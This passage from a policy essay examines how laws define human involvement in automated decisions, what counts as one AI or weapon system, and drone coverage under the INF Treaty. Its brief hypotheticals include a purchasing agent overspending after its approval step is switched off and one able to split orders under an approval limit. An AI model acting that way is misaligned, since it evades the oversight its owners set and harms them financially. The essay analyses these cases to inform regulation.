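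On an ordinary reading, a score that a recruiter consults for every applicant substantially assists the decision. But the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, narrowed the phrase in a rule it adopted in April 2023. Under that rule, the law covers a tool only in three situations:

- the employer relies on the tool's output alone;
- the employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
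- the employer uses the output to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgement.

Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told the *New York Times* that the city had watered down what could have been a landmark law.

A factor's written weight is a poor guide to how much it affects the result. Suppose an employer gives the interview 40% of the total, the software's score 30% and references 30%. Interviewers tend to be polite, so they give every applicant between 75 and 80, and the interview can change an applicant's total by at most 2 points (0.4 × 5). If the software's scores run from 20 to 95, they can change it by up to 22.5 points (0.3 × 75). The software will largely determine the ranking, but the rule does not cover it because the interview has the larger written weight.

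The employer also decides whether its own tool is covered, a discretion that *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls "unfettered". An employer that decides the law doesn't apply need not file anything or give a reason, whereas the EU AI Act requires providers to register the systems they exempt as minor.

### What the audits found

The best-known study of the law is *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues. For the study, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%).

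The other 95% may not have broken the law. Some employers may not have used such software, and others may have used it in a way that the agency's rule did not cover. The students could see only what employers had posted, and may have missed documents that were hard to find. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing audit is not evidence of a violation. They also found that nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them.

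The study describes the law's first months. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the agency and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same number of companies and found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

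The word "potential" matters because the auditors had much the same difficulty as the students. In a statement reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller's office said the agency struggled to identify violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) reports that the agency has agreed to most of the recommendations. Better handling of complaints will help only if applicants know that software has assessed them, and an employer that considers itself outside the law does not have to tell them.

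### California: from "facilitate" to "replace"

The November 2024 draft rules from California's privacy agency covered technology that replaced human decision-making or "substantially facilitated" it, meaning that a person used the output as a key factor. Businesses and Governor Newsom objected, and in May 2025 the agency dropped "facilitate". CalMatters reported the agency's estimate that the change would cut first-year compliance costs from $834 million to $143 million, and that 90% of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply.

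California's final rules, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027, cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that a business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses an output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it and any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This is stricter than a literal reading of "solely", because the clerk who presses "confirm" without analysing the output would not count as involved. The requirements are close to the European guidelines, but California's are binding.

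California's Civil Rights Council kept the word "facilitate", which the state's privacy agency dropped. The council's employment rules, in force since October 2025, cover any computational process that makes a decision about employment or "facilitates human decision making". This is probably because the rules mostly apply an existing ban on discrimination to new tools. Employers may not discriminate whether or not they use software, so a wide definition adds little to their costs beyond keeping records. The privacy rules create new duties, including notices and, in many cases, a way to opt out, so each extra tool they cover adds to the cost of complying.

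### Colorado: the return of "substantial factor"

Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered systems that made a consequential decision, such as one about a job or a loan, or were a "substantial factor" in making it. The threshold for "substantial" was low, since a factor only had to be generated by an AI system, assist the decision, and be "capable of altering the outcome".

That act never took effect. Governor Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing concern about overregulation, including federal pressure on state AI laws. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

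The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* drops "substantial factor" and covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be a "non-de minimis factor", meaning more than a trivial one, and it must affect the outcome. This second condition replaces a test of whether the output could affect the outcome. The presence of a human reviewer alone does not take a decision out of scope. People can request human review after an adverse decision, to the extent that it is commercially reasonable.

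The law leaves the details to the attorney general's rules. In August the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposed two definitions of "de minimis". Standard 1 treats a factor as de minimis only if its impact is trifling, trivial or incidental. Standard 2 treats it as de minimis if it "is not a substantial factor", which may be the case when other factors played a significantly larger role. Standard 2 would thus bring back "substantial factor", which legislators had removed from the statute, and give it a more demanding meaning than it had in 2024.

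Under both versions, a score or recommendation is presumed to have material influence if it concerns the person, the decision-maker sees it before or while deciding, and the decision matches it. The versions differ in how a firm can rebut this presumption. Under Standard 1, it can show that the decision-maker recorded a judgement before seeing the output or decided against the output. Under Standard 2, it need only show that a knowledgeable person with authority reviewed other substantial information and that the decision was consistent with that information.

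The department chose Standard 2 in its interim draft of 6 October, according to Crenshaw's (2026) submission for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. Crenshaw welcomes the choice but wants to narrow the presumption by removing the condition that the decision matches the output, arguing that it confuses correlation with causation. The test would instead depend on factors such as whether the decision-maker independently reviewed other information and could reject the result. It is fair to criticize the use of agreement as evidence of influence, because a good reviewer and a good tool will often agree, and the presumption then counts against the firm. But the firm knows how it reached its decision and the applicant does not, so it is reasonable to ask the firm for the evidence.

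The table applies these wordings to one imaginary case. A recruiter sees a software score, reads the CV for two minutes, has the authority to disagree, and follows the score 98% of the time. The employer's written policy gives the score, experience and education equal weight.

| Wording | Result |
|---|---|
| GDPR, "solely" read literally | Outside, because a person decides |
| GDPR after SCHUFA | Probably covered, because the recruiter draws strongly on the score |
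| Local Law 144, the statute alone | Probably covered |
| Local Law 144 with the agency's rule | Outside if the policy reflects practice, because no criterion outweighs another |
| California privacy rules | Outside if the recruiter understands the score and really analyses the CV |
| Colorado, 2024 act | Covered, because the score could alter the outcome |
| Colorado, Standard 1 | Covered, unless the employer proves independent judgement |
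| Colorado, Standard 2 | Presumed covered, but the reading of the CV may rebut this |

### Whether reviewers correct the software

Experiments give reasons to doubt that a trained person with authority and the relevant documents will exercise independent judgement, an assumption behind both California's rules and Standard 2.

Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Each assigned 50 mammograms to standard categories, with a suggestion for each that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced group chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. All of them had the training and authority to reject a suggestion, and they had the primary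 evidence, the mammogram, in front of them.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose among job candidates with the help of AI recommendations, some of which favoured candidates of a particular race. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the recommendations were severely biased, participants followed them about 90% of the time. The participants were online volunteers, not recruiters filling a job, so the exact figure may not carry over to a company.

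People do not always defer to automated systems. Agarwal and colleagues found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that radiologists gave an AI system's predictions too little weight, so access to them did not improve diagnoses on average. A reviewer can therefore have real influence on a decision but make it worse by overruling good advice, which is probably not the influence legislators intended.

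Evidence from everyday administration is scarcer. From 2014, Poland's job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different kinds of help. Clerks could change the result, but did so in only 0.58% of cases. The override rate alone is not enough to tell whether the software was right nearly every time or the clerks lacked the time or confidence to disagree.

It seems to matter whether reviewers make a judgement before or after they see the system's output. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues gave 199 people AI advice on a task about the nutrients in meals. Participants relied less on wrong advice when the design made them stop and think, for example by having them decide before they saw the recommendation, than when the advice came with only an explanation. They also liked these designs less. The result supports accepting a judgement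 recorded before the output appears as evidence, as Standard 1 would have done. Under Standard 2, a reviewer may look at the score first and then find reasons for it in the file.

### The case for narrow wording

Businesses reply that broad wording covers software nobody worries about. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* argues that the August draft risked covering a wide range of ordinary business activity. The technology trade group CCIA (2026) wanted Colorado to raise its threshold, which the group considered significantly lower than California's "replace or substantially replace". Almost every office decision now involves some computed output, and a firm that has to send notices about all of them will spend money without protecting anyone. Applicants may also stop reading the notices.

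Cost is the stronger part of this argument. California's estimate of $691 million in first-year savings is large, though it doesn't count what the dropped coverage would have been worth to the people affected. A narrow test can also encourage good practice, because a firm that can avoid the rules by appointing trained reviewers with real authority has a reason to appoint them. Crenshaw complains that Colorado's presumption weakens that incentive.

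The concern that a law would cover trivial tools is a weaker argument, because drafters can exclude those tools by name without changing the test for programs that rank people. Colorado's statute leaves out calculators, spell-checkers, spam filters and spreadsheets that require human analysis and do not use machine learning. It also leaves out tools that people use solely to summarise or organise information for human review. Some of these exclusions are risky, since a summary that omits an applicant's best qualification can determine the outcome without giving a score.

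A law can also exempt small firms through a separate provision. California's rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in yearly revenue, while Colorado's law has no such limit, as Zweifel-Keegan points out. A legislature worried about the burden on a ten-person company could adopt a revenue test without changing its human-involvement test.

### Measuring a reviewer's influence

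A test of formal presence depends on whether the reviewer has the job, the training and the power to say no. A firm can prove all this with an organisation chart and a training certificate. A test of real influence depends on whether the decision would have been different if the reviewer had judged differently, or if the software had given another answer.

Colorado's definition of meaningful human review covers both the reviewer's position and the reviewer's conduct. The reviewer must have authority and training, and must also consider primary evidence and "not default to the system output". The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the August draft, went further and barred automated tools from assisting the review. It also called for a reviewer who did not make the original decision, whenever feasible.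 Yet in one of its examples, where a shopper is refused a store credit card, the reviewer may stop after checking that the software worked properly and that the shopper's credit score was below the threshold. That review can catch a malfunction, but it doesn't test whether the threshold is reasonable for this shopper.

The time a reviewer has for each decision is a simple indicator of their influence over it. A recruiter who has to check 300 applications in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, with no breaks. The recruiter may have full authority on paper but almost no opportunity to use it. The same calculation applies to someone who approves an AI agent's actions all day.

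A firm could also measure influence directly by mixing 40 closed cases, 20 of them with deliberately wrong scores, into a reviewer's training exercises. A reviewer who corrects 18 of the 20 wrong scores is applying their own judgement, while one who corrects only two is mostly passing on the software's answers. Unlike an override rate, this test distinguishes a reviewer who agrees because the software is right from one who agrees out of habit. None of these laws requires such a test, but under Standard 1 a firm could have offered the results as "persuasive evidence" of independent judgement.

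## What counts as one system: weapon networks and AI agents

A test of human involvement can be applied only once it is clear what counts as the system. A contact mine's sensor, trigger and explosive are all in one case, so its boundary is obvious. But an army may keep its sensors, computers and weapons miles apart, and several companies may supply the parts of one AI agent. Each part may then fall outside a definition even though together they do what the drafters were worried about. If drafters define the system broadly to prevent this, they may also regulate radars and payment software that do no harm by themselves.

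### From "integrated combination" to "operating together"

In November 2024 the draft Geneva text described an autonomous weapon as an "integrated combination" of weapons and other components. The chair later added the word "functionally", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Mexico's delegate considered the addition crucial because it showed that the parts did not have to be physically joined.

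In the December 2025 rolling text of the GGE on LAWS, "functionally integrated" described the whole combination, including the weapon, but by June 2026 it described only the "technological components". A radar and a server that exchange data are integrated with each other even if nothing connects them to a particular missile. On 31 August Russia asked the chair to put "functionally integrated" back in front of "combination", according to the United Nations transcript for that morning. It wanted the text to cover weapons whose attack, target selection and command elements are separate units. France already read the text as covering such weapons.

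At the same meeting, the United States objected to "functionally integrated" and suggested "whose integrated functions enable the system to" identify, select and engage a target. This wording would make clear that the system performs these functions and no single component has to. Australia understood that the text was not meant to cover decision-support systems that only give information to an autonomous weapon. Governments therefore broadly agreed that separate parts can form one weapon, but they had not settled which supporting parts belong to it.

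That afternoon the chair replaced the phrase with "that operate together". According to the United Nations transcript, he said the new words meant the same thing and avoided a term that delegations might understand differently. Britain preferred them because the old ones had no agreed definition. The group adopted "operating together" four days later. The chair put several understandings on record shortly before the adoption, but none of them covers this phrase (United Nations transcript, 4 September).

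Sari disputes in EJIL: Talk! that the meaning stayed the same. On Sari's reading, functional integration implied that a component belonged to the system only if the weapon needed it to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would have stayed outside the system, because the battery can fire without it. Parts can "operate together" much more loosely. In a military network, one sensor may notice a possible target, another confirm it, and a third unit strike, and all three may have different roles an hour later. The combination that counts as the weapon is then not fixed, and it may be impossible to determine in advance.

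Sari is probably right about the wording, and the chair is probably right about what most delegations intended. Nobody at the meeting asked for weather stations to be covered. But a government can now find support in the record for either a wide or a narrow boundary.

### A drone, a radar and a targeting server

Suppose a navy guards a strait with three coastal radars, one server and 12 explosive drones. The radars report the position and speed of every boat. The server compares these reports with a stored profile of fast attack craft and picks a boat without any person's approval. It then sends the boat's position to a drone, which flies there and dives. Only the server can choose a target, because the drones have no cameras, but it needs a drone to attack.

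One night, radar 2 tracks a boat, the server selects it and drone 7 hits it. Together they identify, select and engage a target without anyone intervening. If the Geneva text covered only weapons that carry all their own parts, the navy could move the target-recognition software from the drone to the server and truthfully say that none of its drones was autonomous. Both recent wordings prevent this, but they treat the other equipment differently.

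| Part | "Functionally integrated", as Sari reads it | "Operating together" |
|---|---|---|
| Drone 7 | Inside | Inside |
| Server | Inside, because the drone cannot find a boat without it | Inside |
| Radar 2 | Unclear, because another radar could have done the same job | Inside |
| Radars 1 and 3 | Unclear | Inside if the capability to contribute is enough |
| Weather station that helps plan the drone's route | Outside | Arguable, because it contributes to the attack but not to the choice of boat |

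Any one radar, the server and any one drone make a working chain, so the navy has 3 × 12 = 36 possible chains. It could describe them as 36 autonomous weapons, as 12, or as one. The choice affects what its lawyers have to examine. The December draft asked states to review changes that significantly affect how an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. If the server is part of the weapon, a new boat profile may need such a review, but if the drone alone is the weapon, the navy can change which boats the drone attacks without modifying the weapon.

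A wide boundary has drawbacks too. If supporting equipment needs a legal review, as Sari warns it might, the navy may have to review a radar that it bought years ago to prevent collisions. Paragraph 25 partly addresses this problem, because its words "is capable of" describe the combination and not each component. A combination has to include at least one weapon, so the radar alone is not an autonomous weapon. A lawyer who reviews the combination still has to consider how the radar's errors could lead the server to pick a fishing boat, but that is a narrower job than approving the radar for everything it does.

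The problem gets harder if the radar belongs to an ally. The ally may be sharing its data for traffic control without knowing that a server uses the data to choose targets. Under a literal reading of "operating together", the ally could have acquired part of an autonomous weapon because of a decision in another country's command post, which would be an odd result.

### The parts of an AI agent

Software agents raise the same difficulty, with the complication that different companies often own the parts. An agent usually has five.

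- The model takes in text or images and produces text, including requests to use a tool. By itself it cannot send an email or spend money.
- The scaffold sends the model its instructions, carries out its requests, returns the results and starts the next turn.
- The tools are the services that the scaffold can call, such as a web browser, a database or a payment service.
- The permissions are the accounts, passwords, spending limits and approval rules that determine what the tools will actually do.
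- The deployer is the person or organisation that joins the parts, sets the goal and lets the agent run.

Suppose a furniture shop tells an agent to keep 40 chairs in stock. The scaffold sends the model this goal and a list of tools. The model outputs a request for the current stock, and the scaffold queries the database and returns 28. The model then outputs a request to order 12 more. The scaffold checks the permissions, places the order through the payment service and returns the receipt. The loop ends when the model outputs a message that the task is finished or the scaffold reaches its turn limit.

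Now suppose the supplier sells chairs in boxes of 12 and the model enters 12 in the field for boxes. The shop has bought 144 chairs. At $80 each, it owes $11,520 instead of $960.

The model's developer sold a program that writes text. Volunteers wrote the scaffold and published it for free, with a setting that requires a person to approve each purchase. The payment company built its service for human customers. The shop connected the three and switched off the approval setting, which created an agent that spends money without asking. None of the suppliers had supplied such an agent, and the shop probably understands the parts less well than any supplier does.

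Some agents come mostly from one company. The seller of a coding agent, for example, may supply the model, the scaffold and most of the tools, so the party that built the system is easy to identify. A definition drafted for such products may work badly in the shop's case.

### The "electronic agent" of 1999

American contract law defined software agents long before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model statute that the Uniform Law Commission approved in 1999 and every state except New York has since enacted. It defines an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to electronic records "without review or action by an individual".

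The definition depends only on whether a program acts without human review. It does not mention goals, tools, planning or the number of steps, so it covers both a web page that accepts orders and the shop's purchasing agent. Under Section 14, such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or the resulting terms.

This breadth does little harm because the act mostly makes transactions valid and does not burden those who automate them. Human review does not create a loophole either, because if the shop's owner approves each order, the program may not be an electronic agent for that order, but the owner has made an ordinary contract.

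The act's official comments call an electronic agent a tool of the person who uses it, and say that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for its results. The drafters also foresaw programs that learn and rewrite their own instructions, and left courts to adapt the law to such programs.

The shop would get little help from UETA. Section 10 lets an individual undo some mistakes made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent gave no chance to correct them. For example, it may help a customer who types 12 instead of 1. It does not protect someone whose own agent makes the mistake. It also gives the shop no claim against the companies that supplied the agent's parts, since the act concerns the parties to a transaction, not software makers.

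E-SIGN, a federal law of 2000, uses almost the same definition but adds that the review must be missing "at the time of the action or response". Readers of the Geneva text have to infer that configuring a program last month does not count as reviewing today's order, but E-SIGN's added phrase makes this explicit.

### Model and system in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates models and systems separately. Under its preamble, a model is an essential component of an AI system but becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The Act does not define "agent".

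According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and has an interface, which makes it an AI system. The rules for models and for systems therefore both apply. The Commission describes an agent as processing input from its environment and taking actions that may affect that environment, for example by issuing function calls. Under this description, an agent must be able to act, most often through tools, but it need not take a long series of steps or act without human approval. The Commission calls its views preliminary. The law firm ECIJA reported them in *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (May 2026).

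Under the Commission's approach, an agent is covered because it is an AI system, not because it meets a narrower definition of "agent", so its maker gains nothing by calling it an assistant or a workflow. The weakness is that the Act imposes few duties for the shop's purchasing agent, because buying chairs is not on the high-risk list and there is no separate category for software that can spend money or delete files.

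Autonomy does matter for the underlying model. The Commission notes that a model's level of autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in designating it as posing systemic risk. Developers of such models must consider agentic use in their risk management. But they assess a model before most deployers have connected anything to it, and they cannot test it with every payment service and database that customers may add.

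The boundary affects an ordinary duty under the Act's disclosure rule, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The Commission adopted its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) in July. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*, the draft guidelines said the rule covered an agent that interacts with strangers while doing a task for its user, and applied whenever a provider could not reliably rule out such contact. The rule does not cover an agent that communicates only with another machine, as AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* points out.

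Suppose a restaurant's AI booking agent negotiates with a customer's AI assistant, which then tells the customer that the restaurant is full. If the two agents count as separate systems, the restaurant's agent has dealt only with a machine and owes the customer no notice. If they count as one system, the restaurant's agent has reached a person through an intermediary. The word "directly" favours the first reading, but the customer, who knows that the assistant is AI, may still believe that a person at the restaurant checked the tables.

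### Recent American laws and bills

California's SB 53 addresses autonomous conduct without defining an agent. One kind of catastrophic risk in the act involves a frontier model that acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and engages in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The incident must also have the potential to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

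This clause applies only to conduct without meaningful supervision. It treats the model as the thing that acts, although a model can attack a computer only through a scaffold and tools. A court would probably not excuse a developer on that ground, because the act covers risks to which the developer's model materially contributes. The word "meaningful" leaves a larger gap. If an operator approved a hundred commands without reading them, a developer could argue that the conduct was supervised.

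The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes closer to defining an agent when it defines "artificial superintelligence". To qualify, an AI must let software work autonomously for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives, match or exceed human performance across most domains, and have the potential to change itself in ways that could escape human control. An AI that someone could easily modify to have these features also qualifies.

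The bill thus combines goals, duration and autonomy. Because it requires all the features, it would exclude the shop's agent, which is reasonable for a law about catastrophes, but it would also exclude a program that is superhuman only at breaking into computers, which is harder to justify. The wording on easy modification covers a model whose developer has merely left out the scaffold, but it also makes coverage depend on how easily other people could add one.

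### Singapore's framework and NIST's request

In January 2026, Singapore launched voluntary guidance for companies that use AI agents. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), its digital ministry, MDDI, called this the first framework of its kind. The regulator behind it, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), issued version 1.5 in May. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) has a section on the core components of an agent, which the January version listed as the model, instructions, memory, planning and reasoning, tools, and the protocols through which agents communicate.

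Singapore's framework for agentic AI acknowledged in January that there was no consensus on what an agent is. It described agents as usually planning and acting with some independence, over multiple steps, towards a goal the user sets. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes the systems the framework covers as capable of autonomous planning, reasoning and action.

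Counting steps would be risky in a binding law. An agent that empties a bank account with one transfer does more harm than one that takes 50 steps to book a train. A developer could also bundle several actions into one tool, so that the model makes only one request. Singapore can use the looser description because the framework is guidance, and a company that reads it unnecessarily loses only some time.

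The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards and guidance, not laws. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for information on securing AI agents. The request described an agent system as at least one generative AI model and scaffolding software that gives the model tools to take a range of discretionary actions. It focused on systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves.

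This is the clearest of these definitions on where the system ends, because it names the scaffold. Its condition about lasting changes excludes a chatbot that only looks up facts. But because it requires a generative model, it also excludes other automated agents, such as a trading program that uses a different type of AI, even if that program moves more money. The shop's decision to switch off approval changes how risky its agent system is, but not whether it counts as one.

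| Text | Goals | Tools | Number of steps | Lack of approval | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UETA | No | No | No | Yes | Harm outside a transaction; makers of the parts |
| EU AI Act, "AI system" | Yes, explicit or implicit | No | No | Some autonomy is enough | Special duties for agents outside the high-risk list |
| SB 53, autonomous conduct | No | No | No | Yes | Smaller harms; models below the compute threshold |
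| 2025 Senate bill | Yes, broad ones | No | Long operation | Yes, as autonomous work | Agents that are dangerous in one field |
| Singapore's framework | Yes | As a component | Yes | Some independence | One drastic action |
| NIST's request | No | Yes | No | Discretion is enough | Agents without a generative model |

### Approval settings that a user can switch off

Many agents can run with or without human approval. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has by default asked before changing files or running most commands, but has also had an option, with "dangerously" in its name, to skip these prompts. The U.S. Army removed a similar switch from its Spider munition.

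A law can classify such a product by its default setting, by its setting at the time of the harm, or by the most autonomous setting it offers. A developer could evade a rule based on the default by shipping the product with approval on and explaining in the manual how to turn it off. UETA classifies a program by its actual use, so the same program can be an electronic agent at one time but not another. That works for deciding whether an order is valid, but not for duties that a developer has to meet before selling the product, such as testing.

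The most autonomous setting is a better basis for the developer's duties, because the developer built that setting and can test it. The test still needs a limit, because anyone who can edit an open-source scaffold can delete the lines that ask for approval. If the test counted every possible modification, it would cover every scaffold. A drafter could count only the modes that the developer supplies, and not those that require new code. The Senate bill's phrase about easy modification goes further, and a court would have to decide whether deleting a few lines of code counts as easy.

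The EU AI Act draws a similar line for high-risk systems by defining a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If the provider's assessment covered an approval switch, a customer who uses the switch has probably not made a substantial modification, and the provider stays responsible for the design. A customer who rewrites the scaffold to remove human oversight may well become the provider of a new system.

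The shop could also require approval for only some orders, such as those above $500. The agent could then buy the 144 chairs in 24 orders of six, each costing $480, without ever asking for approval. This could happen even if the agent didn't intend to avoid the limit, for example if a supplier offered a discount on small orders. A limit on total spending per day would catch these purchases.

The option to "always allow" an action raises a question similar to the Geneva dispute over groups of targets. An owner who clicks "always allow orders from this supplier" approves a class of orders and leaves the agent to decide which ones to place, whereas an owner who approves a single order has chosen it. Under the chair's explanation of paragraph 25, a weapon can still fit the description when a human has chosen the class of targets. A law on agents that accepted approval of a class as human review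 would exclude most of the agents that worry people. But a law that rejected all standing approvals would treat a monthly rent payment as autonomous.

If people click through the prompts, even case-by-case approval can become a formality, like the human review of some automated decisions. Singapore's May update added practices on automation bias, according to Baker McKenzie.

### Narrow agents that are broad together

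Companies often divide work among several agents. The European Commission notes that "agentic AI" sometimes refers to more sophisticated arrangements of several agents, though usage is unsettled. If a law counts each agent separately, a company can split one regulated task into several unregulated ones.

Suppose an employer uses four AI agents to process 300 job applications. One copies qualifications into a table, another removes duplicates, a third sorts the table by years of experience, and a fourth invites the people in the top 20 rows to interview. Each supplier could claim that its agent is exempt from the AI Act's high-risk rules because it performs a narrow procedural task, even though the agents together have rejected 280 people. The employer may be the provider of the combined system if it put the agents together and uses them under its own name, but it would first have to recognise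 that the four agents form a single system.

Capability tests have the same weakness if they apply to each model separately. Suppose a developer trains 20 specialised models with 10^24 operations each and adds a program that sends every request to the right one. The group may handle as wide a range of tasks as a single general-purpose model. Its total training compute is 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, but each model used only a tenth of that level. A regulator could argue that the 20 are one model in separate files. The argument would be strong if the developer had trained them together and sold them only as a set, and weak if it had bought them from 20 different companies.

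Treating all connected programs as one system does not always work either. A large company's email filter, payroll program and customer chatbot may all exchange data, but a single risk assessment of all three would not be very useful. Agents are more likely to belong together if they share a goal or if one program assigns them tasks. In the hiring example, the four agents work on the same list, and the output of each is the input of the next.

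The law should usually treat agents of opposing parties as separate systems, however closely they interact. When the shop's agent buys from a supplier's agent, the two programs are "operating together" in the ordinary sense, but UETA treats them as the agents of two parties to a contract. If the law merged them into one system, it would be harder to work out which side had agreed to what. This is a reason not to copy "operating together" into AI law without a further condition, such as a shared goal or a common deployer.

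Singapore's updated framework covers both multi-agent systems and agents from third parties. The distinction is useful because a company can test how its own agents behave together, but can do much less about a third party's agent beyond limiting what that agent may request.

### Who is responsible for a combination

The boundary of a weapon system mostly determines what a state has to review. One state usually owns the radar, the server and the drone, so it remains responsible whichever of them count as part of the system. Under the December draft of the Geneva text, responsibility also "cannot be transferred to machines". With AI agents, the boundary often determines which of several companies has any duty.

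The AI Act divides duties among the model's provider, the system's provider and the deployer. AAIF expects many companies to take another provider's model and add instructions, memory and business data. A company that offers the resulting agent under its own name is generally the provider of an AI system, even if it thinks of itself as a customer.

For high-risk systems, Article 25 requires the provider and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Tools published under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models. The exemption is reasonable because volunteers who publish a scaffold can't sign a contract with everyone who downloads it. But a provider that relies on such a scaffold has to find out for itself how the approval step works.

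At the start of 2026, the Commission had a plan for more guidance on the AI Act, according to Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026). It includes guidelines on responsibilities along the AI value chain and on substantial modification, according to the European Office of Cyprus's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Those two subjects matter more for agents than a definition of "agent" would, because they determine who has to act when a customer adds a tool or removes a safeguard.

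California has dealt with one part of the problem in AB 316, which took effect in January 2026. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI cannot defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law needs no definition of an agent, and it covers the model developer, the shop, and whoever altered the scaffold. Each may still argue that it did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it, or was less at fault than the others.

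In the 144-chair case, the payment company has the best defence because it carried out a valid order. The volunteers can point to the approval setting that the shop switched off. The model's developer might be at fault if it knew that its model often confused boxes with single items and did not warn customers. The shop chose to let the agent buy without approval, so it would probably bear most of the loss, and under UETA it would probably owe the supplier the full price regardless. To recover any of that money from the developer, the shop would need a record of the model's request and what the scaffold did with it. The scaffold is the natural place to keep such a record, but none of the definitions here requires one.

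## When new machines arrive: reinterpretation, amendment and withdrawal

A definition's wording stays fixed while engineers build new machines. When a machine fits a definition poorly, governments can reinterpret the definition, amend it or withdraw from the agreement. The United States interpreted two missile agreements as allowing its armed drones. Five European states left the Ottawa Convention because they wanted to have anti-personnel mines again. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 try to avoid such problems by having an official body keep their definitions up to date.

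### Armed drones under the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It defined a cruise missile as an "unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that stays in the air by aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and a ground-launched cruise missile also had to be a "weapon-delivery vehicle" (Reagan Library, 1987).

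This definition caused no trouble in 1987, when armies flew unmanned aircraft for reconnaissance and target practice but not to deliver weapons. In 2001, the United States began firing missiles from its Predator drone. The Predator has an engine and wings but no pilot on board, takes off from the ground, carries weapons and can fly well over 500 kilometres, so it seems to fit every element of the definition.

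After Washington accused Russia of testing a banned missile, the Russian foreign ministry said in 2014 that American armed drones "evidently are covered by the definition of ground-launched cruise missiles", according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2014). The Arms Control Association's *Russia Still Violating INF Treaty, U.S. Says* records that the ministry later repeated the charge and that the American official Rose Gottemoeller disputed it.

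The State Department answered this and two other Russian allegations in a fact sheet in December 2017 (Defense Mirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty* (2017)). The United States argued that a cruise missile is a "one-way" vehicle, whereas a drone is supposed to return to base. The Russian state broadcaster RT objected that this does not match the treaty's definition, and it was right about the wording, because nothing in the definition requires the vehicle to destroy itself.

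The United States had the stronger argument about the treaty's purpose. The negotiators were worried about missiles that could reach European capitals with little warning, and a propeller aircraft that needs hours to cover the same distance poses a different threat. Few people would also call something that lands on a runway a "missile" in the ordinary sense. But the drafters had replaced that ordinary meaning with a list of physical features, and the American reply depended on restoring it. Russia made the charge only when it needed a counter-accusation.

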